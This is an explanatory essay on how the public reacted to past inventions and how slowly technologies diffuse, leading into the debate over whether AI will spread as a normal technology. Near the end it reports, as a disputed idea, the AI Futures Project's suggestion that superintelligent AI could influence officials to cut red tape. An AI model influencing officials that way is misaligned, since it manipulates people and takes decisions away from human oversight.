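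Investors in the 1840s correctly expected railways to transform the country but overestimated the profits. Odlyzko argues that they had reliable figures showing there would not be enough traffic. He thinks they ignored the figures partly because of a smaller boom in the mid-1830s. Share prices had also fallen after that boom, but many of the lines it paid for later did well, so investors in the 1840s had some reason to think the sceptics would be wrong again. The novelist Charlotte Brontë held railway shares with an original price of £50, which rose to £120 and then fell to £20 by the end of 1849. The *Economist* wrote in 1855 that railways were an honour to the age as engineering but "great failures" as businesses.

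Speculation in British railway shares peaked in the autumn of 1845, before builders had laid most of the track. Many people in Britain therefore lived through the excitement over shares years before they had a station nearby, and the trains that changed their routines began running after investors had lost money.

### The Atlantic telegraph

In August 1858 two ships finished laying a telegraph cable between Ireland and Newfoundland. Until then, news had crossed the Atlantic no faster than a steamship. New York began celebrating at once, and on 17 August sparks from the fireworks apparently set fire to the roof of City Hall. The official jubilee followed on 1 September. Newspaper reports collected in Bill Burns's *1858 Atlantic Cable New York Celebration* put the procession at 15,420 people and more than four miles. Sailors marched behind a wagon carrying a large coil of the cable. Smaller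 places celebrated too, including Burlington, New Jersey, where the organisers wrote in an invitation preserved in *Burlington Celebration* (2026) that "we live in an age of astonishing events" and that this was the greatest of them.

The cable hardly worked. Sending and receiving a single character took about two minutes, and President Buchanan's telegram to Queen Victoria took nearly eighteen hours, according to the Newberry Library's *A Wire Across the Ocean, 1858*. Operators raised the voltage to improve the signal, and the cable failed for good after 23 days. American Heritage's *1858 One Hundred and Twenty-five Years Ago* dates the failure to 1 September, which would mean New York held its great parade on the day the line went dead. Some people later suspected it had all been a fraud.

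A permanent cable followed in 1866 to a quieter welcome, especially in the United States. *A Web Around the World, Part 4* (2022) suggests two reasons: four years of civil war had made the old talk of world harmony seem quaint, and Americans felt the cable should have been working by then. The contrast may be a little overdrawn. John M. Picker, in *Threads across the Ocean*, notes that much of the verse and prose from 1858 reappeared in 1866 with slight changes, so some people still thought there was a market for it. But New York held a hotel banquet this time rather than a four-mile parade, according to Geographic Guide's *Parade on Broadway, north from Hester Street, now Howard St*.

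The 1866 transatlantic cable changed how people did business. Merchants who had been ordering silk from Lyons months ahead, guessing at demand, could now telegraph for the amount they needed. Cyrus Field, the New York businessman who had led the project, found the noon prices from London's Royal Exchange on his desk at nine in the morning. Speculators who had profited from other people's ignorance of foreign prices lost their business.

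Few ordinary people sent transatlantic telegrams. The first rate was about $7.50 a word, when a skilled craftsman earned around $10 a week, so a ten-word message would have cost him more than seven weeks' pay. By 1892 the rate had dropped to 25 cents a word, still a price that suited mainly companies, governments and newspapers. Most people experienced the cable only through more recent foreign news in their morning paper.

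### Electric light

In 1880 the town of Wabash, Indiana, mounted four arc lamps on top of its courthouse. An arc lamp drives a current across a gap between two carbon rods, producing a light far brighter than a gas flame. The Library of Congress (2024) lists Wabash as the first municipality to have electric lighting. In an account that historians have often repeated, a local reporter wrote that people stood silent and "overwhelmed with awe", and that men fell on their knees.

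Accounts of the same evening differ on how noisy the crowd was. The American Social History Project's *Electricity Comes to Wabash, Indiana*, using text from David Nye's history *Electrifying America* (1990), has the reporter insisting on the silence. The Electric Museum's *Brush Arc Lamps* has a loud shout and a band starting to play, followed by the same lines about awe and kneeling. The crowd may have shouted first and fallen silent afterwards, or two reports may have been combined in the retelling. Either way, the famous silence is weaker evidence than it looks. A newspaper in a town that had just bought the lamps also had a reason to make the evening sound momentous.

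Nye has written more than anyone else about this kind of reaction in the United States. He calls it the technological sublime, after the philosophers' word for the mixture of awe and fear that people feel in front of mountains and storms. Nye argues that a great machine, unlike a waterfall, doesn't make everyone feel small, because it makes a few engineers look enormously powerful. *An Unexpected Foray Into Awe* (2017), discussing Nye's theory, adds that machines that awe one generation soon lose that power. A reviewer complained in *Sublime interventions*, published in Times Higher Education, that Nye enjoys the sublime too much and neglects the people who had good reason to hate the machines. American steamboats blew up, and for years after the Civil War dozens of railway bridges collapsed annually.

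Gas lighting had already gone from alarming to ordinary in about twenty-five years. New York began laying gas pipes for street lamps in the 1820s, but householders reasonably feared explosions and fires and at first kept gas out of their homes. By 1840 more of them were accepting it for its convenience, and in 1851 a New Yorker wrote that hardly any respectable house was built without gas fittings.

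Electricity took longer to reach everyone. Nye says in *Comparing the Electrical and Digital Revolutions* (2025), on his blog After the American Century, that building the American system took more than fifty years. By 1914 Maud Lancaster's household manual, quoted in Futility Closet's *Illumination* (2019), was recommending electricity as a servant that never answered back or wanted a day off. She presented it as a household convenience rather than an object of awe, though her readers evidently still needed persuading. About a third of American homes had electricity in 1920 and about two-thirds in 1930, when only about one farm in ten had it.

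The excitement over electricity ended at different times in different places. In a review of Nye's *Electrifying America* (1991), Helge Kragh cites two people from the book. A young woman who visited an exposition in Buffalo in 1901 wrote in her diary about the triumph of science over "the nature-god Electricity". Some thirty years later, when city dwellers had been switching on lamps without a thought for years, a Tennessee farmer said that the greatest thing on earth was to have the love of God in your heart, and the next greatest was to have electricity in your home. Kragh also warns that Nye relies heavily on "Middletown", a supposedly typical American town whose citizens, as the book presents them, are white and mostly middle class. Other groups and other countries may have reacted differently. Kragh notes that Americans happily put electric lights on their Christmas trees, while Danes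 found them almost blasphemous.

People who are used to electricity tend to notice it only when it fails. After a storm cut power to millions of Americans in 2012, Nye wrote that blackouts reminded people how much they depended on a current that normally runs silently into their homes.

### The atomic bomb

On 6 August 1945 President Truman announced that an American plane had dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. The bomb killed tens of thousands of people in the city that day. Nearly everyone elsewhere learned of it from the radio or a newspaper, and the news alone shook them. Paul Boyer's history *By the Bomb's Early Light* opens with a chapter called "The Whole World Gasped" and a magazine's prediction that people would always remember how they heard. Boyer called the first reaction "a psychic event of almost unprecedented proportions", a phrase that *One Nation Underground* repeats. The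 magazine editor Norman Cousins stayed up that night writing a response, according to the National WWII Museum's *From Hiroshima to Human Extinction*.

In a Gallup poll of 26 August 1945, 85 percent of Americans supported the two atomic strikes, and only 1.7 percent of 595 newspaper editorials that year opposed them, according to an American Heritage article on the decision to drop the bomb. But people could approve of the strikes and still fear the weapon. Oregon State University's *Dear Professor Einstein* describes the mood after Hiroshima as a mix of pride, relief and fear. Gallup also asked whether developing the bomb had been a good or bad thing. In September 1945, 69 percent said good and 17 percent said bad. By October 1947, 55 percent said good and 38 percent said bad.

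Within a year of Hiroshima, public attention to the atomic bomb was already uneven. In July 1946 the United States tested two bombs on a fleet of empty ships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The first missed its aim point and sank only a few ships, and for a few weeks the bomb looked less fearsome than its reputation. The second did enough damage to restore that reputation.

In a passage that Kirkus Reviews quotes, Boyer wrote that by 1950 obsessive awareness of the bomb had given way to "diminished cultural attention and uneasy acquiescence". The danger had grown in the meantime. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and early in 1950 Truman ordered work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. Boyer mostly studied what people said and published, so his evidence shows that public talk declined, but private fear may have lasted longer.

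People became used to the bomb several times, and each time a new event or danger made them afraid again. Protest against nuclear weapons revived in the later 1950s, when fallout from tests became a public issue. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) describes its decline after 1963. Protest grew again in the early 1980s.

### The moon landings

The ratings company Nielsen estimated that more than nine in ten American homes with a television watched some of the coverage when Apollo 11 landed on the moon in July 1969. Perhaps a million people travelled to Florida to see the launch, and they had a physical experience that viewers at home missed. Nye, quoted in Patheos' *Technological Sublime* (2011), describes the silence of a rocket's liftoff and the sudden roar that reaches the crowd a few seconds later.

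People could evidently be thrilled by the moon landing without wanting to pay for it. The space historian Roger Launius collected polls from the period and found that through most of the 1960s a majority of Americans did not think the moon programme was worth its cost. The main exception was a poll taken around the time of the landing, when only about 53 percent thought it was.

Television interest in the moon landings fell quickly. In April 1970, nine months after the first landing, none of the main American networks carried a live broadcast by the crew of Apollo 13, who were on their way to make the third. Minutes after the broadcast, an oxygen tank on the spacecraft exploded. The networks returned to the story at once, and tens of millions of people watched the crew come home. NASA cancelled three later missions that year, and the last astronauts left the moon in December 1972.

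The moon landings never became part of anyone's ordinary life. Viewers lost interest in them, as they might in a television series. This loss of interest is easy to confuse with absorption into daily life, since people may stop talking about a new technology either because they have come to rely on it or because they are bored with it.

### Aeroplanes, fertiliser and containers

On 17 December 1903 Orville and Wilbur Wright made four powered flights near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, the longest lasting 59 seconds. Newspapers reported the flights, contrary to the popular belief that the press ignored them. The *Virginian-Pilot* of Norfolk ran the story on its front page the next morning, but it had no reporter at the scene and invented much of the detail, including a flight of three miles. Other papers printed versions of the same account. The Associated Press man in the brothers' home town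 of Dayton, Ohio, reportedly turned the story down because he did not consider a flight of under a minute to be news.

Readers had good reason to doubt reports of the Wright brothers' first powered flights in December 1903. Nine days earlier, a flying machine that the scientist Samuel Langley had built with government money had fallen into the Potomac River. In May 1904 the Wrights invited reporters to a field near Dayton, but their machine barely left the ground. The first accurate eyewitness account of their later flights appeared in January 1905, in a magazine for beekeepers. That October Wilbur flew 24 miles. The brothers then stopped flying for more than two years because they feared rivals would copy their design before they had sold it. In 1906 *Scientific American* published doubts about their claims.

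The aeroplane caused a sensation in August 1908, when Wilbur Wright flew in front of a crowd near Le Mans in France. His first flight lasted less than two minutes, and it convinced the French press at once. A month later, Orville crashed during trials near Washington, killing his passenger. The aeroplane had worked for almost five years before the public believed in it.

Synthetic fertiliser got far less attention. In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber showed that he could make ammonia from hydrogen and the nitrogen in the air, and in 1913 the chemical company BASF began making it on an industrial scale at Oppau. Chemists understood its importance, since one of them, William Crookes, had warned in 1898 that the world would run short of wheat unless someone found a way to fix nitrogen. But the product looked much like fertilisers that farmers already bought, and during the First World War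 most of the output went into explosives. Oppau became famous in 1921, when a store of fertiliser there blew up and killed more than 500 people. The food that the fertiliser made possible reached people as bread that looked the same as before.

In April 1956 the American haulage businessman Malcom McLean sent a converted tanker, the *Ideal-X*, from Newark to Houston with 58 shipping containers on its deck. About a hundred guests had lunch and watched a crane load the ship, according to Marc Levinson's history *The Box* (2006). McLean's staff calculated that loading it cost less than 16 cents a ton, compared with $5.83 for loose cargo. That saving eventually reshaped world trade, but for years few people outside shipping noticed.

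### The telephone at home

The telephone began as a spectacle. Alexander Graham Bell patented it in March 1876 and showed it that summer at the Centennial Exhibition in Philadelphia. The next year, audiences paid to hear voices and music arrive by wire at his lectures. A talking machine could still seem uncanny. Thirty years earlier, the inventor Joseph Faber had exhibited a figure in London that spoke through an artificial mouth. *A Web Around the World, Part 4* includes the account of a visitor who thought the figure's voice sounded like something from a tomb.

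For *America Calling* (1992), the sociologist Claude Fischer studied how people in the United States used the telephone up to 1940. He drew on company archives, national statistics and a close study of Antioch, Palo Alto and San Rafael, three towns in northern California. In the towns, he and his assistants went through local newspapers and household records and interviewed elderly residents. He also compared the telephone with the car, which spread in the same years.

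Telephone companies at first sold the telephone as a tool for business and for household tasks such as calling the doctor or ordering groceries. Many managers regarded chatting as a misuse of the line, and the industry did not advertise sociable calls in earnest until the 1920s, decades after customers had begun making them. Women in particular used the telephone to keep up with friends and relatives. Farm families, who had the most to gain from talking to neighbours, took it up early, and in 1920 telephones were slightly more common on American farms than in American homes overall.

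Fischer concluded that the telephone did not radically change how Americans lived. They used it mostly to do more of what they already did, including talking to people nearby. He found little sign that it dissolved local communities, as some had feared, or made people much more cosmopolitan.

His evidence supports this fairly well for the period he studied. About 35 percent of American homes had a telephone in 1920 and about 37 percent in 1940, with a rise and a fall in between. Many families gave theirs up in the Depression, which suggests they could live without them. The share of farms with a telephone dropped from about 39 percent to 25 percent over the same two decades. Most homes did not have a telephone until after the Second World War, so larger effects may have come after the period the book covers. Some real changes, such as how much less a mother worried when she could ring the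 doctor at night, would also be hard to detect in a study of three towns.

In the early 1990s, the British media sociologist Roger Silverstone and his colleagues Eric Hirsch and David Morley studied how families in the London area used televisions, computers and telephones. They compared the way machines come to seem ordinary to taming an animal, and called it domestication. A household first acquires the device, then finds a place for it among the furniture. Next it fits the device into the day, with habits and rules about who may use it and when. Finally, household members use it to show other people who they are, for instance by talking about what they watched last night. The household also changes a little along the way.

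This account describes the telephone well. It explains how people can talk about a machine less while using it more, because they now talk about what their sister told them on the phone. It helps less with technologies that never enter the house, such as the Atlantic cable or the atomic bomb.

The communication scholar Vincent Mosco went further in *The Digital Sublime* (2004), arguing that technologies such as electricity and the telephone become important social forces only when they stop being objects of wonder and become banal. The two Atlantic cables fit his claim, since New Yorkers celebrated one that soon failed and largely took for granted the one that changed trade. But part of this pattern is to be expected, because a technology can change most people's lives only if most people use it or depend on it, and people eventually get bored with anything they use every day. The atomic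 bomb is an exception, since it helped to end a war within days and altered relations between the great powers while it was still terrifying.

Wonder can also persist, or even grow, in the next generation. John Lienhard, an engineer who wrote about his family for the University of Houston, had a father born in 1893 into a community without telephones, cars or electric light. Lienhard grew up in the 1930s, when all of these were common, yet he thought that as a child he was more aware than his father of living in a remade world. This is one man's memory from long afterwards, but children who hear stories about life before the telephone may find the contrast sharper than someone who saw telephones arrive gradually.

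### What made an invention feel dramatic

The table compares the cases. The dates are approximate and mostly describe Britain and the United States.

| Technology | First public reaction | How long the excitement or fear lasted | When use became routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | Wonder, foreboding, share speculation | About a generation; five years for the speculation | From about 1850 for London commuters; by the 1870s for long journeys |
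| Atlantic telegraph | Parades in 1858, little fuss in 1866 | Weeks | From the 1870s for business; never for most private messages |
| Electric light | Awe and celebration | Years in cities; into the 1930s on farms | 1920s in most American towns |
| Aeroplane | Garbled reports in 1903, a sensation in 1908 | Into the 1930s at least | 1960s, with jet travel |
| Atomic bomb | Shock, fear and approval | About five years, with later revivals | Never used in daily life |
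| Moon landings | A huge television audience | Less than a year | Never used in daily life |
| Telephone | Curiosity at exhibitions and lectures | A few years | By about 1950 in most American homes |
| Synthetic fertiliser | Little outside chemistry and industry | Hardly any excitement | 1950s and 1960s |
| Shipping container | Little outside shipping | Years of conflict on the docks | 1970s |

Every invention that caused a sensation did so through an event with a specific date, such as an opening, a first message or a presidential announcement. Physical shock often added to the effect. Nye notes that steam locomotives shook the ground and gave off an unfamiliar smell, and the arc lamps at Wabash were dazzling. Danger and ceremony also held people's attention. Apollo 13 showed the effect of danger, and Nye gives ceremony much of the credit. The Frailest Thing's *American Technological Sublime*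 traces his emphasis on ceremony to the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who studied how shared rituals hold a society together.

A technology could become a public event without danger, ceremony or a visible demonstration, but it seems to have needed witnesses whom the public trusted. The Atlantic cable endangered nobody in the crowd on Broadway, and nobody there could see or hear it working. The atomic bomb arrived without any ceremony, and most Americans never felt a blast. The Wrights' flights were dangerous and took place on definite dates, but hardly anyone watched them, and people who read about them had no good reason to believe the reports.

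Inventions were also more likely to become public events if they came first. The 1866 transatlantic telegraph cable had nearly everything that had made the 1858 cable exciting, and it worked, but Americans celebrated it less because they had already celebrated the earlier one.

The *Ideal-X* voyage is harder to explain, because it was the first of its kind for McLean's company and had invited guests. The guests saw a crane putting metal boxes on an old tanker. The coil of wire that New Yorkers saw on a wagon in 1858 was hardly more impressive to look at, but New Yorkers understood at once what it was for, because they had spent their lives waiting for ships to bring news from Europe. Few people in 1956 had ever thought about what it cost to load a ship. Longshoremen had, because loading ships was their job, and within a few years their union was fighting over how many of them a container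 ship would need.

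## How slow adoption spreads a large change over decades

The first container ship sailed in 1956, but containers did not dominate world trade until the 1970s. Many technologies have taken this long to spread, and some much longer. A slow spread can make a very large change feel ordinary, because each year brings only a small part of it. The slow-change view of AI rests mainly on this point.

### The arithmetic of gradual adoption

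Economists often describe diffusion with an S-shaped curve called the logistic curve:

s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

Here s is the share of people or firms that have adopted the technology by time t, t0 is the time when that share reaches half, and k sets the speed of adoption. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo trace the approach to the economist Zvi Griliches, who used such curves in 1957 to describe how farmers in the American Midwest took up hybrid corn.

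The share of people who have the technology, s, grows at a rate of k × s × (1 − s) a year, where k is a constant that sets how fast the technology spreads. Adoption is slow at first because few people have the technology and others have little chance to learn from them. It is fastest, at k/4 a year, when half the population has the technology, and it slows again when only reluctant people remain. Going from 10 percent to 90 percent takes about 4.39/k years.

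If adoption follows a logistic curve and takes 30 years to go from 10 to 90 percent, the growth rate k is about 0.146 per year, and adoption rises by about 3.7 percentage points in the fastest year. If it takes 5 years, k is about 0.88 and the fastest year adds about 22 points.

| | Slow case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | 16 years | Under 3 years |
| From 10% to 90% | 30 years | 5 years |
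| Added in the fastest year | 3.7 points | 22 points |

In the busiest year, someone with a hundred acquaintances would see about four of them adopt the technology in the slow case and nearly two a month in the fast case.

An adoption curve describes a population, and individuals may experience the same change quite differently. A household gets electric light on one evening, which can be as startling in the thirtieth year of adoption as in the first. Slow adoption spreads those evenings over a generation, so households are not all startled in the same year. It does less to soften the change for people whose trade the technology replaces, since they may still lose their jobs in a single month.

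The formula also assumes that everyone eventually adopts the technology, but it is hard to tell from early figures where adoption will stop. And it counts adopters regardless of how much they use the technology, so someone who asks a chatbot one question a month counts the same as someone who works with it all day. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that once they measured how intensively countries used technologies, the spread no longer followed a logistic curve.

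### How long countries have taken

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) estimated how long countries took to adopt 15 technologies after their invention, from steamships and railways to MRI scanners and the internet. The data cover 166 countries between 1820 and 2003, with many gaps. Comin and Hobijn had enough data to make estimates for 1,278 country-technology pairs, and considered 836 of those estimates plausible and precise.

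They estimated when each country got its first telephone from how growth in telephone use slowed, rather than simply looking up the date. In their model, use of a new technology grows quickly at first and then settles towards a steadier trend, so a country where growth is still slowing sharply probably started recently.

Comin and Hobijn (2010) put the average lag between invention and adoption at 45 years. In an earlier version of the paper, the average was 47 years and the median was 35. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries studied, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years.

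Countries generally adopted newer technologies sooner after their invention. The lag shrank by an average of 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented. This pattern was almost the same before and after 1950, so the acceleration began long before computers. Comin and Hobijn acknowledge that the trend must eventually end, because a lag cannot fall below zero.

Fink and colleagues extended the data to 31 technologies and 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. They write in their summary that lags fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. Their detailed estimates for this century are shorter, at 7 years for 3G mobile networks and 2 years for 4G. But for mobile networks, they counted everyone who lived within reach of a signal, even those without a phone that could use it.

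Some recent technologies have also spread slowly. Fink and colleagues estimate a lag of 37 years for electric cars and 56 for solar power. The figure for cars depends heavily on the chosen invention date. They use 1973, the year of a General Motors prototype, but manufacturers were already selling electric cars in the 1890s.

The 47-year average is a poor guide to how quickly American office workers will take up AI. It includes many poor countries, and Britain and the United States adopted most technologies much earlier than the rest of the world. It also mostly measures how long a technology takes to reach a country, before it spreads through the population. The downward trend is more relevant, and it supports the expectation that AI will spread faster than electricity did.

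### Why factories had to be rebuilt

A technology can be in use for decades before it changes much. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power stations in 1882. Around 1900, only 3 percent of American homes had electric light, according to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. The economic historian Paul David (1989) suggested that people at the time might well have said dynamos were "everywhere but in the economic statistics".

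A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine that turned long shafts under the ceilings, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. Owners had to put machines near the engine even when that didn't suit the order of the work, and they often stacked workshops on several floors to keep the shafts short. The shafts turned whenever any machine was running, and one breakdown could stop a whole building.

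When factory owners first adopted electricity, they replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. Productivity barely improved, according to History News Network.

The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own small motor, which engineers called unit drive. Without heavy overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-story building with machines arranged in the order of the work. Workers could start and stop their own machines. This gave them more decisions to make, so they needed more training and different contracts.

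An owner with a sound multi-storey building had little reason to pull it down, so the new layouts mostly appeared in new factories. Engineers and architects also had to learn how to design them. Electric motors did not supply half the power in American factories until about 1920. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes a marked acceleration in manufacturing productivity after the First World War and attributes it to the new kind of factory, which saved on buildings and equipment while raising output per worker.

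The people of Wabash had marvelled at their electric lamps about forty years earlier. Most of the public excitement about electricity came long before most of its economic effect, and few people in the 1920s would have seen a better factory layout as part of the same change.

### Computers and the productivity J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in *The New York Times Book Review*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American firms had been buying computers for years, but productivity was growing more slowly than it had in the 1950s and 1960s. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David 1990) uses the history of the electric motor to explain why a delay between adopting computers and seeing productivity gains was to be expected.

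Output per hour in the United States grew by about 1.5 percent a year between 1973 and 1995 and by about 3 percent a year over the next decade. This increase is roughly what David's argument implies, though it lasted only about ten years before growth slowed again.

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) argues that part of the delay before a new technology raises productivity comes from how statisticians measure output. When a firm takes up a major new technology, its employees spend time on training, redesigning procedures and putting data in order. Statisticians count the wages for this work as a cost, but mostly do not count the better procedures as output, so measured productivity dips. Later the firm benefits from procedures it has already paid for, and measured productivity rises faster than actual productivity. On a graph, the dip and the rise form a J.

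Suppose a firm of 100 people assigns ten of them to reorganise its work around AI for a year, while the other ninety carry on as before. The firm sells about 10 percent less with the same payroll, so its measured productivity drops by about 10 percent, even if the reorganisation was worthwhile.

A useless technology would also produce a dip, so an optimist can explain away low productivity for a long time by saying that the upturn in the J-curve is still to come. Better evidence comes from following individual firms. McElheran and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, found that American manufacturers that adopted AI lost productivity in the short run, especially the older firms. Early adopters that survived later grew faster, but leaving out the firms that did not survive probably makes the recovery look better than it was.

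### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest argument that AI will follow this pattern. They distinguish stages from inventing a method to changing how society works, each with its own obstacles. Narayanan gives an example of each in slides based on their Knight First Amendment Institute essay.

| Stage | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
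| Products | An AI code editor | Developers must make a capable model reliable and useful |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | People need time to learn and to change habits |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Organisations and laws have to change |

Self-driving cars show how hard it is to turn a method into a product. They have to learn partly on real roads, and developers can expand the trials only as fast as safety allows. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this process took more than two decades, compared with a few hours for AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. AlphaZero could play millions of games against itself without putting anyone at risk.

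People can be slow to adopt a product even when it costs them nothing extra to try. In late 2024, ChatGPT began offering "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering. Almost a year later, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose one on any given day, according to Narayanan and Kapoor.

Adaptation can be slower still because it often needs many people to agree. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the mid-twentieth century, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI often speeds up parts of a job that were not holding it up. If drafting takes up a tenth of the time needed to get a building approved, an AI that drafts instantly shortens the wait by at most a tenth. They think competitors in law and in science may use the time they save to outdo each other, with little benefit to anyone else.

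Safety concerns slow adoption most where mistakes can do serious harm. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, quotes and disputes a passage in which Narayanan and Kapoor describe about 50 uses of machine learning to predict how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of them still rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Epic's more ambitious tool for detecting sepsis seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms.

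On this argument, faster progress in AI research would do little to speed up social change, because the obstacles are mostly outside the AI system and it cannot remove them by improving its own design. For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor were puzzled when readers became more receptive to their view after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025. They had never predicted that AI would stop improving. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

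The oliviahelens essay points out that a gradual start does not make AI continuous with earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor need their account of the obstacles, as well as the gradual start, to rule out an abrupt change later.

### The exchange with the AI 2027 authors

The AI Futures Project replied in the summer of 2025 that Narayanan and Kapoor focused on the most cautious adopters, when the boldest would determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital needs meetings, a large budget, technicians and training courses to adopt a sepsis tool, but a doctor can get a second opinion from ChatGPT by typing a question. The reply cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year.

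The two sides cite very different figures for doctors' use of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, but often for tasks like writing up dictated notes. Only about 12 percent used it to help with a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023. The surveys asked different questions of different doctors, so neither side's figures settle the matter. But a rise of one point in a year is hard to reconcile with the idea that doctors had already handed over a large share of their judgement to AI.

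The AI Futures Project has a stronger reply, that AI could have enormous effects without spreading through the whole economy. In its scenario, the adopters who matter most are AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies have few regulators, know how to use their own products and want to automate AI research. If they succeed, they could build far more capable systems while most other firms are still deciding whether to adopt AI. The logistic curve of adoption by ordinary firms would then be a poor guide to AI's future effects.

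The group also rejects hours of use as a measure of importance. Amazon has changed retailing even though most people spend only a few minutes a week on it. An official could use AI in a single sitting to work out a tariff policy that affects the whole world. This is a fair point about the size of AI's effects, but someone who pays the tariff might never know that AI was involved.

The two groups agree about much of the near future. Their joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published by Asterisk in November 2025, accepts that AI is a normal technology until someone builds "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans. Until then, they expect industries to hand tasks over to AI gradually, as firms come to trust it and build new procedures around it. They also agree that strong AGI would not be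 normal at all if companies developed and deployed it within the next decade.

The two sides disagree about whether strong AGI can be developed in a laboratory. *AI 2027* says it can, probably within a decade, once AI automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think building it would take long experience in the real world, which would slow its development as it slowed that of self-driving cars. They expect that for at least 50 years there will be many jobs in which people outperform the best AI. Both sides predicted that AI would spread gradually until strong AGI exists, so a gradual spread before then is not evidence for either.

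### First use and reorganised work

People have adopted AI very quickly. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025 and more than 900 million in February 2026, a little more than three years after its launch. The February figure equals over a tenth of the world's population.

Narayanan and Kapoor warned against reading too much into ChatGPT's early growth. It reached 100 million users in about two months, but most were curious people trying something famous, and a year later it had only about 200 million. They were right that two months of growth could not show whether people would change how they worked. But ChatGPT grew from about 200 million weekly users in August 2024 to 800 million fourteen months later, which is difficult to explain as a burst of curiosity.

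The typical ChatGPT user does not use it much. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, 2025), which studied the service's traffic with OpenAI's cooperation, found that about 700 million weekly users sent some 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or fewer than four a day each on average. Around 70 percent of the messages were unrelated to work.

An August 2024 survey of American adults shows the same gap between use and dependence. The original "normal technology" essay, in a passage that the AI Futures Project quotes, reports that 40 percent of adults had used generative AI, but that it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours, or 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week for the average worker. The researchers estimated that this could raise labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percent. Use at work has certainly grown since, so these figures are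 better as a starting point than as a description of 2026.

The same survey found that generative AI had spread faster than the personal computer, which only 20 percent of adults had adopted after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a computer was expensive and that its early owners may have used it for many more hours than people use AI. Both points weaken the comparison, but AI's low price is also a reason to expect it to spread faster, so it would be odd to disregard the price difference entirely.

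Firms have adopted AI more slowly than individuals. The US Census Bureau regularly surveys a large sample of American businesses about AI. It originally asked whether they had used AI in producing goods or services in the past two weeks. Roughly 4 percent said yes in late 2023, and about 10 percent two years later. Late in 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, including marketing and accounting, and the share rose to around 18 percent within a few weeks. Most of that increase came from the new wording rather than from new adoption.

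The Census figures give a small shop the same weight as a large employer, so they understate how many people work for firms that use AI. McKinsey's surveys, which include many larger companies, give much higher numbers. In its mid-2025 survey, 88 percent of respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function. Only 23 percent said it was scaling up AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with some independence, anywhere in the business. No more than 10 percent said it was scaling up agents in any single function, such as IT or marketing.

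About 39 percent of McKinsey's respondents reported any effect on their organisation's operating profit, and most of those put the effect below 5 percent. The companies that gained most were nearly three times as likely as the others to have fundamentally redesigned how people worked. This fits David's account of factories, although successful companies may simply be better at both redesigning work and making money. Agents have also improved a lot since the survey, so the 23 percent is a baseline rather than a current figure.

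The curve for trying AI is already steep, much closer to the five-year case than the thirty-year one. The curve for reorganising work around AI started later and was still near the bottom in 2025. A logistic curve looks much the same early on whether it ends up covering everyone or only a minority, so we cannot tell from these figures how far the reorganisation will go.

### Whether AI can speed up its own adoption

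AI might be able to help redesign the workplaces that adopt it, which electric motors could not do for factories. This is the best reason to doubt that AI will spread as slowly as electrification did.

Part of AI's advantage is that it is software, which a company can deliver without wiring houses or rebuilding offices. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this but think it has made diffusion only slightly faster, because delivery was just one of several obstacles. Employees still have to learn what the model is good for, and employers have to decide what to do with the time it saves.

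The AI Futures Project thinks AI will also get past many of the later obstacles. The group calls AI "near-trivial to integrate" into existing work because it is general and in some ways like a person. A lawyer can consult it as she would a paralegal, and employees often use it without their company's permission. An AI that writes software could connect itself to a firm's old databases and help write the new procedures. A sufficiently capable one might need no more preparation than a new employee does.

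New firms could speed things up further. The new factory layouts spread slowly partly because the old buildings stayed usable for decades. A start-up that organises itself around AI has no old building to write off, and it can take customers from established firms without waiting for them to change. Employees of the established firms might see little happen for years and then lose their jobs quite suddenly.

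The evidence from 2025 only partly supports this argument. OpenAI was sending engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help fit its models into their work, which suggests that integration took effort. The lawyers and programmers who adopted AI quickly mostly used it within existing jobs. Some obstacles are also not technical. For example, an AI can draft a liability rule in seconds, but a legislature still has to pass it. The AI Futures Project suggests that superintelligent AI could influence officials to cut red tape. This is possible, but it assumes capabilities whose arrival is in dispute.

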